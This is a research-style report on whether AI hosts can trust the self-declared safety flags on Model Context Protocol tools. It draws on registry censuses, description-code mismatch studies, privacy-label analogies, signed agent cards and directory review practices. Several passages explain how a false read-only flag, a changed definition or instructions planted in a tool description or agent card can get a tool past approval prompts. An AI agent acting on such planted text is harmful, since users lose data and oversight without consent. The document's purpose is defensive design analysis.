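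The evil bit is the limiting case of the calculation above. If every attacker leaves the bit at 0, attack packets and harmless packets are marked safe at the same rate, 100%. Reading the bit then does not change the probability of an attack, so a firewall that followed the proposal would have given up its defences without any evidence that a packet was safe.

Of the two firewall rules, though, only the one that forbids dropping packets marked harmless does damage. If a sender does declare its own packet an attack, the firewall can sensibly drop it without knowing whether the sender is honest.

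An unverified flag value is a relaxing claim if believing it would justify fewer checks than no flag at all, and a restricting claim if it would justify at least as many. If a host decides how to treat a tool with no flags, then lets flags add checks but never remove them, no server can get lighter treatment by lying than by sending no flags. The host can therefore accept restricting claims from any server without estimating how many are hostile. It needs some reason to believe the server before accepting a relaxing claim.

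False restricting claims can still do harm. Bellovin's document notes that wrongly setting the bit to 1 may cause a denial of service, in which legitimate traffic doesn't get through. Wrongly declaring a tool destructive mostly hurts the tool's own author, because users tire of the extra prompts and may remove it. Users may also start routinely approving prompts without reading them, including prompts about other tools.

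A wrong claim does more damage if it affects the whole session. The Model Context Protocol blog discusses a possible annotation, such as `seesUntrustedData`, that would let the host tighten approvals for all later calls once the tool has run. A carelessly written server could then set the flag on a harmless lookup and tighten approvals for every other server's tools. A host can limit this by letting the user override restrictions that come only from another tool's claim. Draft SEP-1913, a proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations, applies the asymmetry over time. As the blog describes it, the declared sensitivity can rise but never fall.

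A claim that would normally reduce scrutiny can also justify an extra check when it conflicts with other evidence. If a developer marks a tool called `delete_file` as read-only, either the name or the flag is probably wrong, and a host could reasonably warn the user about the mismatch.

### Flags that can only relax

Under MCP's pessimistic defaults, a missing flag counts as the riskier of its two values. *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for Model Context Protocol's official C# library, confirms this for all four flags. A flag can therefore change what the host does only when it is set to the safer value, and the change always makes the host less strict.

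| Value that differs from silence | What a host could drop if it believed the value |
| --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint: true` | The confirmation before the call |
| `destructiveHint: false` | The warning about lost data |
| `idempotentHint: true` | The question before repeating a failed call |
| `openWorldHint: false` | The inspection of the output for planted instructions |

The pessimistic defaults and the asymmetry together lead to Hosmer's conclusion for approval decisions. If a host follows both strictly, its checks on an unknown server's tools will be the same whatever flags the server sends. Flags that repeat the defaults change nothing, and the host shouldn't accept flags that relax them.

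Spahr-Summers's question has a more encouraging answer for hosts that don't follow the pessimistic defaults. Many hosts normally run tool calls without asking. An explicit `destructiveHint: true` could lead such a host to show a dialog it would otherwise have skipped. The flag is then a restricting claim, which the host could accept from any server. Whether a value relaxes or restricts depends on what the host does when the flag is missing, and the specification can only recommend that behavior.

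New flags could also start from a different default. One open proposal would add an `unsafeOutputHint`. If hosts applied their ordinary checks to all tools and extra checks to those with the hint, it could only add restrictions. The hint would then be useful even from an unknown author, as long as that author had some reason to send it.

### When silence pays better than honesty

A host that runs unlabelled tools without asking but interrupts the user for tools labelled destructive puts honest authors at a disadvantage. If two file-deleting tools are identical except that one author has set `destructiveHint: true` and the other has left it out, the labelled tool produces a dialog on every call and the unlabelled one never does. Users who compare them will probably prefer the one that interrupts less. The author who left out the label hasn't lied, and may never have read the documentation.

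Access control researchers call it an attribute hiding attack when someone deliberately withholds information about themselves to gain access. *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (Griesmayer and Morisset, 2013) gives the example of an organisation with Austrian and French members, where nobody may review a document submitted by someone of the same nationality. For a document submitted by an Austrian, one possible policy refuses anyone who declares Austrian nationality and allows everyone else. A reviewer with both nationalities can get around this policy by declaring only the French one.

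An alternative policy allows anyone who declares French nationality and refuses everyone else, so no one gains by hiding a nationality. Griesmayer and Morisset call a policy resistant if, whenever it allows a request, it also allows the same request with more information added. A resistant policy can still be incorrect. This one admits the reviewer with both nationalities even after full disclosure, although the rule was supposed to keep that reviewer out.

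Crampton and Morisset (2012), in *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems*, define a closely related property, monotonicity, which means that removing information from a request never leads to a better decision for the requester. They note that version 2.0 of XACML, a standard language for access policies, doesn't guarantee this, so even careful designers can face the problem. *PTaCL* (2011), which describes another policy language, proves that hiding attributes gives an attacker no advantage under certain conditions, including that the system allows a request only when the policy's answer is clearly "allow". MCP's pessimistic defaults also resolve missing information cautiously.

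The comparison is limited because this research deals mainly with information that people withhold. A system can check a passport before it accepts a claim that someone is French. MCP has no equivalent way to verify `readOnlyHint: true`, so a host that allows calls based on that declaration would reward false declarations instead of omissions.

A host might want to protect itself from false flags without rewarding authors who omit flags. To protect itself from false flags, it must ask for approval to run a tool with flags whenever it would ask for the same tool without them. To avoid rewarding omission, it must run a tool with flags without asking whenever it would do so for the same tool without them. Together, these conditions require the same decision with or without the flags, so the host must ignore any unverified flag that an author is free to omit.

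A directory can require every tool to declare all four flags before listing it. An author who used to leave out `destructiveHint: true` must then either declare it and accept the prompts or falsely declare the tool non-destructive to avoid them. Websites faced a similar choice under P3P, a format for declaring privacy practices to browsers, after browsers began blocking some cookies from sites that declared nothing.

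## How complete and accurate self-declarations are

A host can act on a flag only if the server sent one, and should do so only if the value is usually right. Several research groups counted flags in 2026, so how often servers send them is fairly well measured. Nobody seems to have checked a large sample of flags against what the tools do. The best evidence on accuracy is about a related self-report, the tool's written description. Two older systems, one for websites and one for phone apps, give some idea of what happens to declarations once something depends on them.

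### How many tools carry flags

Trofimov and Novikov (2026) made the largest count, in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. On 27 July 2026 they copied the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, and sent a `tools/list` request to all 9,234 servers with a remote address. Slightly more than half (4,838) returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. Of these tools, 74.0% came with at least one flag and 61.7% came with all four.

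Those figures depend heavily on one publisher, listed in the registry as io.github.pipeworx-io. It runs 1,274 of the servers that answered and supplies 44,227 tools, or 45.0% of the total, and every one of those tools has all four flags. Among other publishers' tools, 52.8% have at least one flag and 30.3% have all four.

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) found no flags on 58.8% of the 2,766 tools offered by 195 servers that run on the user's own machine. These servers came from a random sample of 400, drawn from the 7,258 active ones that the registry lists as packages on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript software. A script launched each sampled server once, without credentials or repairs. The 195 completed the opening exchange of messages, 150 failed to do so, 53 needed credentials, and two packages were unavailable.

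Afsar had earlier run the same script on 24 hand-picked servers, a mix of reference servers and popular community ones. Sixteen started, and only 41.5% of their tools lacked flags. According to Afsar, this is because hand-picked samples contain many reference servers, which tend to carry flags.

A smaller study found far fewer flags. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for MCP projects, ranked them by stars and kept 100 after screening them by hand. Of the 1,856 tools on these servers, 325 had annotations.

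| Sample | Tools | With at least one flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote servers in the official registry | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 52.8% |
| Random draw of local npm servers | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| Hand-picked reference and popular servers | 200 | 58.5% |
| 100 popular servers on GitHub | 1,856 | 17.5% |

### Why the counts differ

The two registry studies cover different servers. Trofimov and Novikov could test only remote servers, because testing a local one means running its code. Afsar tested only local ones. The npm packages in that group made up 30.7% of the registry in August 2026, down from 35.1% in July. A company that hosts a server for its customers may have more reason to fill in the flags than someone who published a package once and stopped maintaining it, but neither study tested this.

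Chance may explain much of the rest. In Afsar's sample, 72 servers had flags on every tool, 122 had flags on none, and one offered no tools. Because no server flagged only some of its tools, the sample behaves more like 194 observations than 2,766. One server alone offered 300 tools, almost 11% of the total. The flagged share among the remaining tools is 34% if that server carries flags and 46% if it doesn't. That 12-point difference is about as large as the gap between Afsar's 41.2% and the 52.8% for remote servers.

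The popular GitHub servers have fewer flags, which is harder to explain because Afsar's account of hand-picked samples implies they should have more. They may have become popular before the flags were introduced in March 2025, in which case their maintainers would have to go back and add them. Yao and colleagues have some evidence that popularity doesn't help. Among the destructive tools their automated filter picked out, 43% of those in the 200 most-starred repositories had neither a destructive flag nor a confirmation step on the server, compared with 34% in the remaining repositories.

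Excluding the one large publisher, roughly half of the tools in the registry carry at least one flag. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog attributes the uneven coverage to the decision to make annotations optional, which limited the work for server authors. A host that follows the pessimistic default will probably show a prompt on every call to any tool from an unlabelled local server.

### What the flags declare

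A flag can also be present without anyone having thought about it. Each of the four flags can be true, false or missing, which gives 81 possible combinations, and Trofimov and Novikov found 66 of them in use. One combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) covers 39.9% of all tools. This combination is the large publisher's template, and its share drops to 7.3% when that publisher's tools are excluded. Among the remaining tools, the most common combination is no flags at all, at 47.2%.

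Other authors do vary their flags. Among servers that have several tools and send any flags, 76.7% use more than one combination of flags. But on the median server, a single combination covers about four-fifths of the tools.

`destructiveHint` is set on 65.8% of all tools but provides little information, because most of these tools are also declared read-only, which makes the value irrelevant. Only 12.9% of all tools have a meaningful `destructiveHint`, and only 3.1% are declared potentially destructive. Excluding the large publisher barely changes this last figure, to 3.2%.

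The true share of destructive tools is probably much higher. Yao and colleagues judged from the code that 319 of the 1,519 tools in 40 registry repositories (21%) were destructive. The comparison is rough because they sampled source code instead of live remote servers, and their definition of "destructive" includes sending messages and running arbitrary commands, which the schema's definition need not cover. Even so, the difference between 3% and 21% is too large for definitions alone to explain.

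Most of the gap seems to come from missing flags. Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive flag nor a confirmation step on the server, though the 95% interval is wide, from 43% to 88%. A missing flag is dangerous only if the host relies on explicit warnings instead of applying the pessimistic default.

The declared values also lean strongly towards relaxing claims. Excluding the large publisher, authors declare at least 26.0% of tools read-only, about eight times as many as they declare destructive. This ratio is not evidence of dishonesty, because many tools do only read data. But a host that accepts only restricting claims, whoever makes them, would disregard most of what authors have declared.

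### Descriptions compared with code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, asked whether tools do what their descriptions promise. For each tool they distinguish the functionality that the description claims (Φ_claim) from the functionality in the code (Φ_act), and the side effects that the description discloses (Ψ_claim) from those that the code produces (Ψ_act). A tool is inconsistent if

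Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

Under the second condition, a description is inconsistent if it omits a side effect, but not if it warns of one the code never produces. "Description" here means the tool's name, input schema and text, but not its flags.

The definition yields seven kinds of inconsistency, which Shi and colleagues illustrate with a tool for finding files by name. The last column below is a separate step that shows what would happen if an author set the flags honestly from the description without looking at the code.

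| Kind | Description | What the code does | Likely effect on flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overclaimed functionality | Search local and cloud files | Searches only local files | None, or too cautious |
| Undeclared functionality | Search local files | Also searches cloud storage | False claim of a closed world |
| Misclaimed functionality | Search local files | Deletes the file | False claim of read-only |
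| Ambiguous functionality | Process local files | Searches by name | Hard to say |
| Resource overconsumption | Search local files | First indexes the whole disk | Usually none |
| State mutation | Search local files | Also changes the folder's permissions | False claim of read-only |
| Data leakage | Search local files | Also uploads the query | False claim of a closed world |

Shi and colleagues built a detector, DCIChecker, that looks for these cases in two stages. The first stage analyzes the source code without running it. It locates each tool's definition and main function, follows calls to other functions in the same project up to three levels deep, and extracts sensitive operations such as network requests and reads of secret settings.

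In the second stage, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) compares the description with the collected code. The detector asks the model once whether the two are consistent and once whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, the detector gives the model both lines of reasoning and asks it to decide. It uses both questions because the model tends to give whichever answer the question suggests. On a sample of real tools, asking only about consistency caught 47% of the inconsistent ones. Asking only about inconsistency caught all of them, but about one in five of the tools it flagged was actually consistent.

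The team ran the detector on 2,214 Python servers, which offered 19,200 tools. Of those tools, 2,170 had no description. Shi and colleagues suspect that some developers don't know that the Python library copies a tool's description from a comment in the code and leaves it empty if there is no comment. The detector compared the other 17,030 tools and judged 1,907 inconsistent (11.2% of those compared and 9.9% of all tools).

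At least one inconsistent tool was present on 775 servers (35%). The 183 servers with three or more account for 60% of all inconsistent tools, and the tools on one server often have the same kind of problem. Shared templates and writing habits are a likely cause. A host that finds one bad description on a server therefore has good reason to distrust the others.

### How much the detector misses

DCIChecker's reported recall, the share of truly inconsistent tools it catches, is 97.46%. This overestimates its recall on ordinary servers because of how Shi and colleagues chose their test sample. They took 200 tools that the detector had classified as inconsistent and 200 that it had classified as consistent, and two of the researchers checked each tool by hand. They found eight false alarms in the first group and five missed cases in the second, so the detector had caught 192 of the 197 inconsistent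 tools in the sample.

In the full collection, tools judged consistent outnumber the others by about eight to one, but the sample gives the two groups equal weight. Each missed case in the sample therefore represents many more missed cases than that weighting suggests. Applying the error rates from each half of the sample to the group it came from gives different results.

| Detector's verdict | Tools | Inconsistent in the sample | Estimated inconsistent tools |
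| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inconsistent | 1,907 | 192 of 200 (96.0%) | 1,831 |
| Consistent | 15,123 | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 378 |

The estimated recall is then 1,831 / (1,831 + 378), or about 83%. The estimated number of inconsistent tools rises to around 2,200, which is 13% of those with descriptions. Because the 2.5% is based on only five cases, its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.8% to 5.7%, which puts recall between roughly 68% and 94%.

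The count also depends on how inconsistency is defined. In an earlier study, *Don't believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted tools into four levels of agreement between description and behaviour, concentrating on behaviour the description leaves out. Shi and colleagues rebuilt this method because no runnable version was public, and it detected 90 of their 197 inconsistent tools. It did worst on overclaiming, ambiguity and heavy use of resources, which it wasn't mainly designed to find.

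### Which mismatches matter for approval

Three-quarters of the inconsistent tools have a problem with their functionality, and the most common kind, at 35.4%, is overclaiming. A file search that promises to cover cloud storage and doesn't will annoy the user, but this matters little for approval policy because the tool does less than the user agreed to.

Undeclared side effects are the main problem in 24.8% of the cases, or about 470 tools, which is 2.8% of the tools with descriptions. This share is probably closer than the headline figure to how often descriptions omit something a person would want to know before approving a call. It is too low, though, because the count includes each tool only under its main problem, and some tools have two.

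In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a tool places orders on a cryptocurrency exchange. According to its description, every order needs the user's explicit approval in a confirmation prompt, but the code submits the order immediately. Another tool is described as running SQL queries "safely" on a database of salaries, but its code runs any statement it receives and saves the changes. A third is described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploads them to an outside service.

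All three count as overclaiming a safeguard, which is dangerous because a user or host may rely on the claim and drop its own check. The published figures don't separate missing safeguards from missing features, so the share of overclaimed tools that are dangerous in this way is unknown.

It is also unclear how many of these mismatches would appear in the flags. An author who forgot to mention in the description that a weather tool stores each city in a usage history might well have labelled the tool read-only too. But an author could just as easily write a careless description and set the flags carefully, since there are only four. The 2.8% is therefore only a reasonable guess at the order of magnitude for false flags.

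### Flags compared with behaviour

Neither census can be used to judge how accurate the declarations are. Trofimov and Novikov called no tools, and they point out that measuring the gap between declarations and behaviour would require analysing the implementations. Afsar called no tools with side effects.

Yao and colleagues come closest, because they had both the flags and the code. But they looked only at destructive tools and focused on whether a person gets to approve the call. They found that a "safe" flag would let a destructive call through in 5.4% of pairs, or at least 10.6% once they added tools that their filter had missed. They didn't publish error rates for the other flags, or for tools wrongly flagged as dangerous.

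*MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) tests how servers behave at run time, although it too starts from descriptions and other metadata rather than the flags. It runs servers in an isolated environment to see whether they produce network traffic, then compares the result with whether their metadata suggests that data will leave the machine. Nine of the 33 runs produced traffic, and in four of those nine the metadata had not suggested it.

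The sample is tiny, and some of the four cases may be errors by the program that interprets the metadata, so four in nine is only weak evidence of an alarming rate of undeclared traffic. In 14 further runs, the metadata suggested outgoing data but none appeared. The metadata could still be correct, because the tool may send data only with certain arguments or with valid credentials.

A study of the flags themselves would also need to establish the correct values, and careful people disagree about them. Yao and colleagues had two people label 60 tools without seeing the labels language models had given them. The two people were sure about whether 56 of the tools were destructive, and the models disagreed with them on five of those. Each time, the models had labelled as destructive an action that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. If one label in 11 can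 differ because of interpretation, an error rate of a few percent in tool authors' flags would be hard to distinguish from disagreement about what "destructive" means.

### When software acts on the declaration

The directories already use a server's flags in deciding whether to list it. According to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, missing annotations are the most common problem with submissions and account for 30% of rejections. OpenAI also lists incorrect or missing labels as a common cause of rejection. Neither company gives the number of submissions or the share of labels that were wrong.

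A rule of this kind will certainly raise coverage, but its effect on accuracy is less certain. A script can detect a missing flag, but finding a wrong one requires a reviewer who understands the tool. Anthropic's sample definition puts `readOnlyHint` next to the tool's name, although the schema puts it inside `annotations`. An author who copied the sample would have filled in the field for the directory, but a host following the schema wouldn't find the flag.

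Websites made similar self-declarations under P3P, a privacy standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2002. A site could send its cookies with a compact policy, a string of short codes that stated what data it collected and why. By default, Internet Explorer blocked cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, if they came without a compact policy or with one that declared certain uses of personal data. A missing policy thus counted as a bad one, much as a missing flag does in MCP. The browser couldn't check whether a policy was true, so a site could get its cookies accepted by sending the right text.

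In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) checked compact policies from 33,139 websites for errors such as misspelled codes, missing required codes and contradictory combinations. They found errors on 11,176 sites, or about a third, including 21 of the 100 most visited sites and 134 sites with a TRUSTe privacy certificate. Under its default settings, Internet Explorer allowed cookies for 98% of the invalid policies.

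Some errors were plainly accidents. But thousands of sites had identical invalid P3P policies, which circulated on the web as a remedy for blocked cookies. The people who copied them were fixing a broken website and may never have thought of the policy as a statement about privacy. Internet Explorer made this easy by ignoring codes it didn't recognise. By 2012 Google was sending an English sentence instead of the codes, stating that it was not a P3P policy, and the browser accepted Google's cookies.

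The study has limits as evidence about incentives. Leon and colleagues looked for faults in the policies themselves, so they would have missed a well-formed policy that misdescribed the site. They also had no comparison group of sites whose cookies no browser would block. The copied remedies are still good evidence that the blocking rule produced false declarations, because those strings served only to get past it.

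MCP's flags would be easier to abuse than compact policies in one respect, because a false `readOnlyHint: true` takes one word to write and is still valid, so a host can't reject it as malformed. Internet Explorer accepted nonsense policies because it treated unknown codes as harmless, but a stricter browser could have refused them. Developers also have little incentive to misstate flags today compared with compact policies, so the flags may not get much more accurate without checks.

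### Labels that only inform people

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to declare an app's data practices when they submit a new app or an update. The App Store displays these declarations as a privacy label. No software uses the label to block anything, so a developer gains nothing from a false label except any goodwill from people who read it.

Even so, the labels are often wrong. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,759 iPhone apps from the British App Store, checking each for tracking code and recording its network traffic at first launch. Among the apps whose labels declared no data collection, about 80% contained at least one tracking library, and about 69% contacted a known tracking company's servers during that first launch. The second figure is stronger evidence because an app may contain a tracking library that is switched off.

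For apps that declared that they collected data, the corresponding figures were about 93% and 92%. The label is therefore somewhat informative, since a person who chose only apps that declared no collection would encounter less tracking. But two out of three of those apps would still track them, so skipping a phone's privacy checks for those apps would be a serious mistake.

Many developers seem to make inaccurate declarations without intending to deceive anyone. For *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels* (2022), Li, Reiman and colleagues watched 12 iPhone developers fill in Apple's privacy label for one of their own apps, then interviewed them. The developers misread Apple's definitions, declared data they didn't collect and omitted data they did. Code from other companies was particularly difficult, because a developer who adds an advertising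 library may not know what data it sends. A developer whose MCP server passes each call to someone else's service has the same problem when setting `readOnlyHint`.

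## What makes a server trusted

MCP leaves each host to decide which servers are trusted. People usually call a server trusted because the user installed it, the user's own organisation runs it, or a directory has reviewed it. The decision to skip a prompt depends more narrowly on whether the server's `readOnlyHint: true` is likely to be accurate.

The host would have good reason to believe the flag if it knew who the author was, if the definition it received was the one the author published, and if the author was competent to label tools correctly and had something to lose if a label was false.

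### One condition at a time

A server can meet any one of these conditions and still have a wrong flag. Suppose a well-known maker of sales software publishes a connector on its own domain. One tool, `merge_contacts`, combines duplicate records and deletes the spares, but it is marked `readOnlyHint: true` because the developer copied the definition of `find_contacts` and forgot to change the flag. The user loses records even though the host knows who the author is.

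MCP requires no cryptographic proof of who runs a server, so trust rests on a web address or a local file path, as *MCP-38* points out. The official registry provides somewhat better evidence of identity. It ties 71.8% of its names to a GitHub account and the rest to an internet domain that the publisher has shown it controls, according to Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*. But users can learn very little about a name's owner from an account opened last week.

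An unaltered tool definition is only as trustworthy as its author. An attacker can write a `get_weather` tool that copies files, label it read-only, and sign the package. The signature will be valid because the package reaches the user exactly as the attacker made it.

An honest author can still mislabel a tool through lack of competence. Hyunje_kim's team, which had declared a session-creating tool read-only, had completed both individual and business verification with OpenAI. OpenAI's rejection cited a mismatched developer name as well as the flags, so the reviewers were treating identity and labelling as separate problems. Competence without honesty isn't enough either, because a skilled attacker knows which value removes the approval prompt.

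Competence also depends on whose definitions the author has learned. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* now count an irreversible send as destructive, although under MCP's schema sending an email only adds a message. They also allow `openWorldHint: false` for a tool confined to a private account on an outside company's servers, which contradicts the forum advice that any outside connection counts as open-world. An author normally sends the same flags to every host, so a label that is correct for ChatGPT would be misinterpreted by a host that takes `openWorldHint: false` to mean that nothing leaves the computer.

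A two-person firm that earns all its income from one connector could be ruined by a false label. It could still publish one by mistake if it doesn't know that the storage service it calls discards old versions whenever a file is saved.

When a host needs all four conditions to hold, its trust in a flag is limited by the least reliable one. Suppose a "read-only" flag has a 0.1% chance of being false because of impersonation, 0.1% because of tampering, 0.1% because of malice and 3% because of honest error. The total chance is at most 3.3%. Perfect signatures would eliminate impersonation and tampering but leave at least a 3% chance that the flag is false. If a harmful call is as bad as 50 prompts, that is still too high to skip the prompt, because the threshold is 2%.

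### Signed agent cards

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets one agent hand a task to another, perhaps in a different organisation. Each agent's server publishes an agent card, a JSON document at a standard web address. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) describes the card as listing the agent's skills, each with a name and a free-text description, and giving the address where clients send tasks. The client reads the card to decide whether to delegate a task, much as an MCP host reads a tool definition.

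Unlike an MCP tool definition, the card has a field for signatures. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, version 0.3 added the field and version 1.0 set the signing procedure. The publisher's software converts the card to a canonical form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes regardless of spacing or field order, and then signs those bytes. The client converts the card the same way before checking the signature, and the check fails if anyone has changed a skill or an address since the card was signed.

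Signing an agent's card protects against tampering. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the AG2 agent framework, explains that someone who alters a card could send calls to another machine, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities the agent doesn't have.

The publisher can also advertise false abilities. A card might offer confidential tax advice while the agent behind it sells every document it receives, and the publisher's signature on that card would still be valid. According to *A2ABreak* (2026), a signature confirms who published a card but not whether the skills it lists are true. *We Have All the Cards* warns that a correctly signed card can even contain instructions intended to influence the agent that reads it.

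Signing agent cards is optional in A2A, and the specification recommends that clients verify signatures when they are present, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). This check alone is not enough, because an attacker who can alter a card can also delete its signature. The client also has to know in advance which publishers sign their cards and refuse unsigned cards from them.

A signature makes it easier to hold a publisher responsible. If the tax agent's clients find their papers for sale, the signed card is evidence that the publisher promised confidentiality. This gives the publisher a reason to keep the promise, provided the key belongs to a person or company that the clients can find.

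### What "trusted" means in practice

The usual reasons for trusting a server support the four conditions to different degrees.

| Reason for trust | Known author | Unaltered definition | Competent author | Something to lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user installed it | Perhaps only an address or package name | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| The user's organisation runs it | Yes | Usually | Unknown | Yes, staff answer to their employer |
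| A directory reviewed it | Depends on the directory | At the time of review | Partly tested | Its listing, and perhaps legal claims |

Installing a server shows that the user wanted what it offers. In Claude, a connector (Anthropic's word for an MCP server that a user connects) gets the label "Custom" if the user added it, and Anthropic says it hasn't reviewed these connectors.

The argument for trusting an installed server is stronger if it runs on the user's own computer without a sandbox. The user has already let the program run there, so a hostile author could read the user's files without waiting for a tool call. A prompt before each call would add little protection against such an author. It would still help if an honest author had mislabelled a tool that deletes files, because the user could stop the model from deleting the wrong one. The argument doesn't apply to a remote server,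 which gets most of its information about the user from the calls.

A server that the user's organisation runs is the easiest to trust on identity and motive. But its labels may be worse than a commercial vendor's, because a developer who writes a tool for colleagues may have no outside reviewer to satisfy. Users can also mistake a server that an administrator has approved for one that the organisation runs. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner adds a connector for the whole organisation, according to Anthropic, but the server behind it can belong to any outside company.

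### What the directories require

Anthropic's directory requires every tool to have a title and the applicable hint, either `readOnlyHint: true` for a tool that only reads or `destructiveHint: true` for one that modifies or deletes data. According to Anthropic's review criteria, these flags "determine auto-permissions in Claude". Read-only tools can run without a confirmation for each call, while destructive tools always require one. A tool that modifies data but is marked `readOnlyHint: true` can therefore skip this check.

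Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists the server with a Community label. It may choose some servers for a closer review, in which people run a functional test of each tool, and it gives those that pass a Verified label. It favours connectors that are highly useful to Claude's users, which may not be the ones that could do the most harm. Tools run the same way under either label, so a tool flagged "read-only" apparently gets the same automatic permission whether or not a reviewer has ever run it.

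Even the Verified label doesn't mean that Anthropic has found a connector to be safe. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Connector verification* said the company had reviewed these connectors "for quality and security". The current version refers to quality and compatibility, and adds that verification isn't a security audit.

OpenAI requires an explicit true or false for each of `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint`. For a time it also required a written explanation of the values, as OpenAI's *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* announced. The plugin guidelines have since dropped this requirement, and a developer whose flags fail the automated review can instead appeal with an explanation. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* still refers to the written justifications but makes clear that they never override a flag, so describing a tool as "functionally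 read-only" in the form has no effect if the server sends `readOnlyHint: false`.

Dropping the explanations probably weakens protection against liars very little, because they can write a plausible sentence as easily as they can set a false flag. It may make honest authors' flags somewhat less accurate, because having to explain a value helps them notice when it is wrong.

Both companies also have rules that make tools easier to label correctly. Anthropic rejects any tool that accepts both read and write web requests, even if its description explains which are safe. OpenAI wants a separate tool for each operation and forbids general-purpose tools that can run operations its reviewers haven't seen individually. These rules exclude many tools that no single set of flags could describe correctly on every call.

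### Who the developer is, and what the developer promises

OpenAI is stricter about identity than Anthropic. A developer must verify an individual or business name before publishing under it. To show control of the server's domain, the developer must also place a token from OpenAI on that domain or an eligible parent domain, according to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*. Anthropic's directory doesn't require such proof, but its policy (Anthropic, 2026) requires verified contact information and makes developers responsible for confirming that they own or control the addresses their software connects to.

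Developers who submit software to Anthropic's directory warrant that the information they give is accurate and up to date, and that their software complies with the directory's policy, which requires descriptions to "precisely match actual functionality". Under the terms, they must also cover Anthropic's losses from claims about their software. Anthropic can remove a listing at any time but has no duty to monitor it.

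Developers differ in how much they have to lose under these terms. Anyone with a paid Claude plan can submit a connector, and a promise to cover losses means more from an established company than from someone with no assets. The developer also makes these promises to Anthropic, so it is unclear whether a user whose records disappear can rely on them. OpenAI also requires policy attestations and warns that misrepresentation or hidden behaviour may lead to removal.

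### What reviewers can't see

OpenAI's reviewers receive a test account, a video demonstration and eight test cases written by the developer, five in which the plugin should act and three in which it shouldn't. OpenAI says only that it may perform automated scans or manual reviews, so a listing doesn't prove that a person has called every tool. In replies to the *Roundup* post, one developer whose app kept failing the test cases reported finding no log entries suggesting that anyone had tested the server, though the developer may have missed something.

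A reviewer who calls a remote tool sees its response and any effects visible in the test account, but not the code or what the server does with the data afterwards. Because the developer supplies the test account, a malicious developer can program the server to recognise it and avoid harmful actions during the review. A review can also miss damage by a tool built in good faith if the damage occurs only in unusual circumstances. For example, a tool might delete old files when an account runs out of space, but the test account will probably never be that full.

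### Changes after approval

A review applies to the server as it was on the day of the review. According to Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing*, developers add or change tools on a listed server by deploying the change, without resubmitting it to Anthropic. An earlier version of the page added that there was no scheduled re-review and that Claude would pick up the new tools on the next connection. The current version omits that statement, and the directory policy promises "initial and ongoing reviews" without giving a schedule.

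OpenAI stores the tool definitions it has reviewed and compares them with the live server's every day. It removes deleted tools from the listing as soon as a scan finds them missing, and withholds new tools until they pass automated checks. If a tool has changed, ChatGPT keeps using the old definition until the new one passes.

But calls go to the live server, so a server change takes effect before any scan can find it. Suppose `open_note` only reads notes, and its developer changes it to also mark each opened note as read for the whole team. The developer sets `readOnlyHint` to `false` at the same time. The new code runs immediately, but ChatGPT keeps using the old flag until the next scan, or longer if the checks hold up the update. During that period, the flag ChatGPT uses is wrong even though the developer has labelled the tool correctly. Developers can avoid this by publishing the more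 cautious flag first and deploying the new code once that flag is live.

A host can protect itself against changed definitions by pinning them:

1. When the user or an administrator approves a tool, the host puts the definition into a canonical form and computes its hash.
2. It stores the hash with the approval.
3. Whenever it receives a new tool list, it computes the hash again.
4. If the two differ, it suspends the approval, shows what has changed and asks again.

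The hash has to cover the flags as well as the name, description and schemas. MintMCP, a vendor of software for managing MCP connections, alerts administrators when a server adds or removes a tool, or changes a tool's title, description or signature (probably its inputs and outputs). Annotations aren't on that list, so a tool that switched from destructive to read-only with no other change might not trigger an alert.

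Version numbers are a poor substitute for a hash. API Evangelist (2026) examined 66,954 publication records and found that the official registry gives a version to each server as a whole and has no field for changes to individual tools. Almost 97% of the version numbers were in the standard format, but a host could not use them to identify which tool had changed.

A host could ask fewer questions by silently accepting changes that only make the flags more cautious. It should still ask about a new description, because the model reads that text and someone may have added instructions to it.

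### How often definitions change

Nobody seems to have measured how often tool definitions change across many servers, but Bharti measured changes to servers' entries in the official registry. The study covers 120 snapshots from 30 April to 28 July 2026, during which the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active servers. For each snapshot, Bharti hashed every server's whole entry and, separately, its description, which covers the server as a whole in at most 100 characters.

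| Time since first seen in the cohort | Entry had changed | Description had changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% |

These figures are much lower than the daily rate would suggest because the same servers changed repeatedly. On a typical day 1.47% of entries changed. If each change had fallen on a random server, 1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰, or about 36%, would have changed within 30 days. Instead, the busiest 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes, and three-quarters never changed. If tool definitions follow a similar pattern, asking again after each change would rarely bother the users of most servers.

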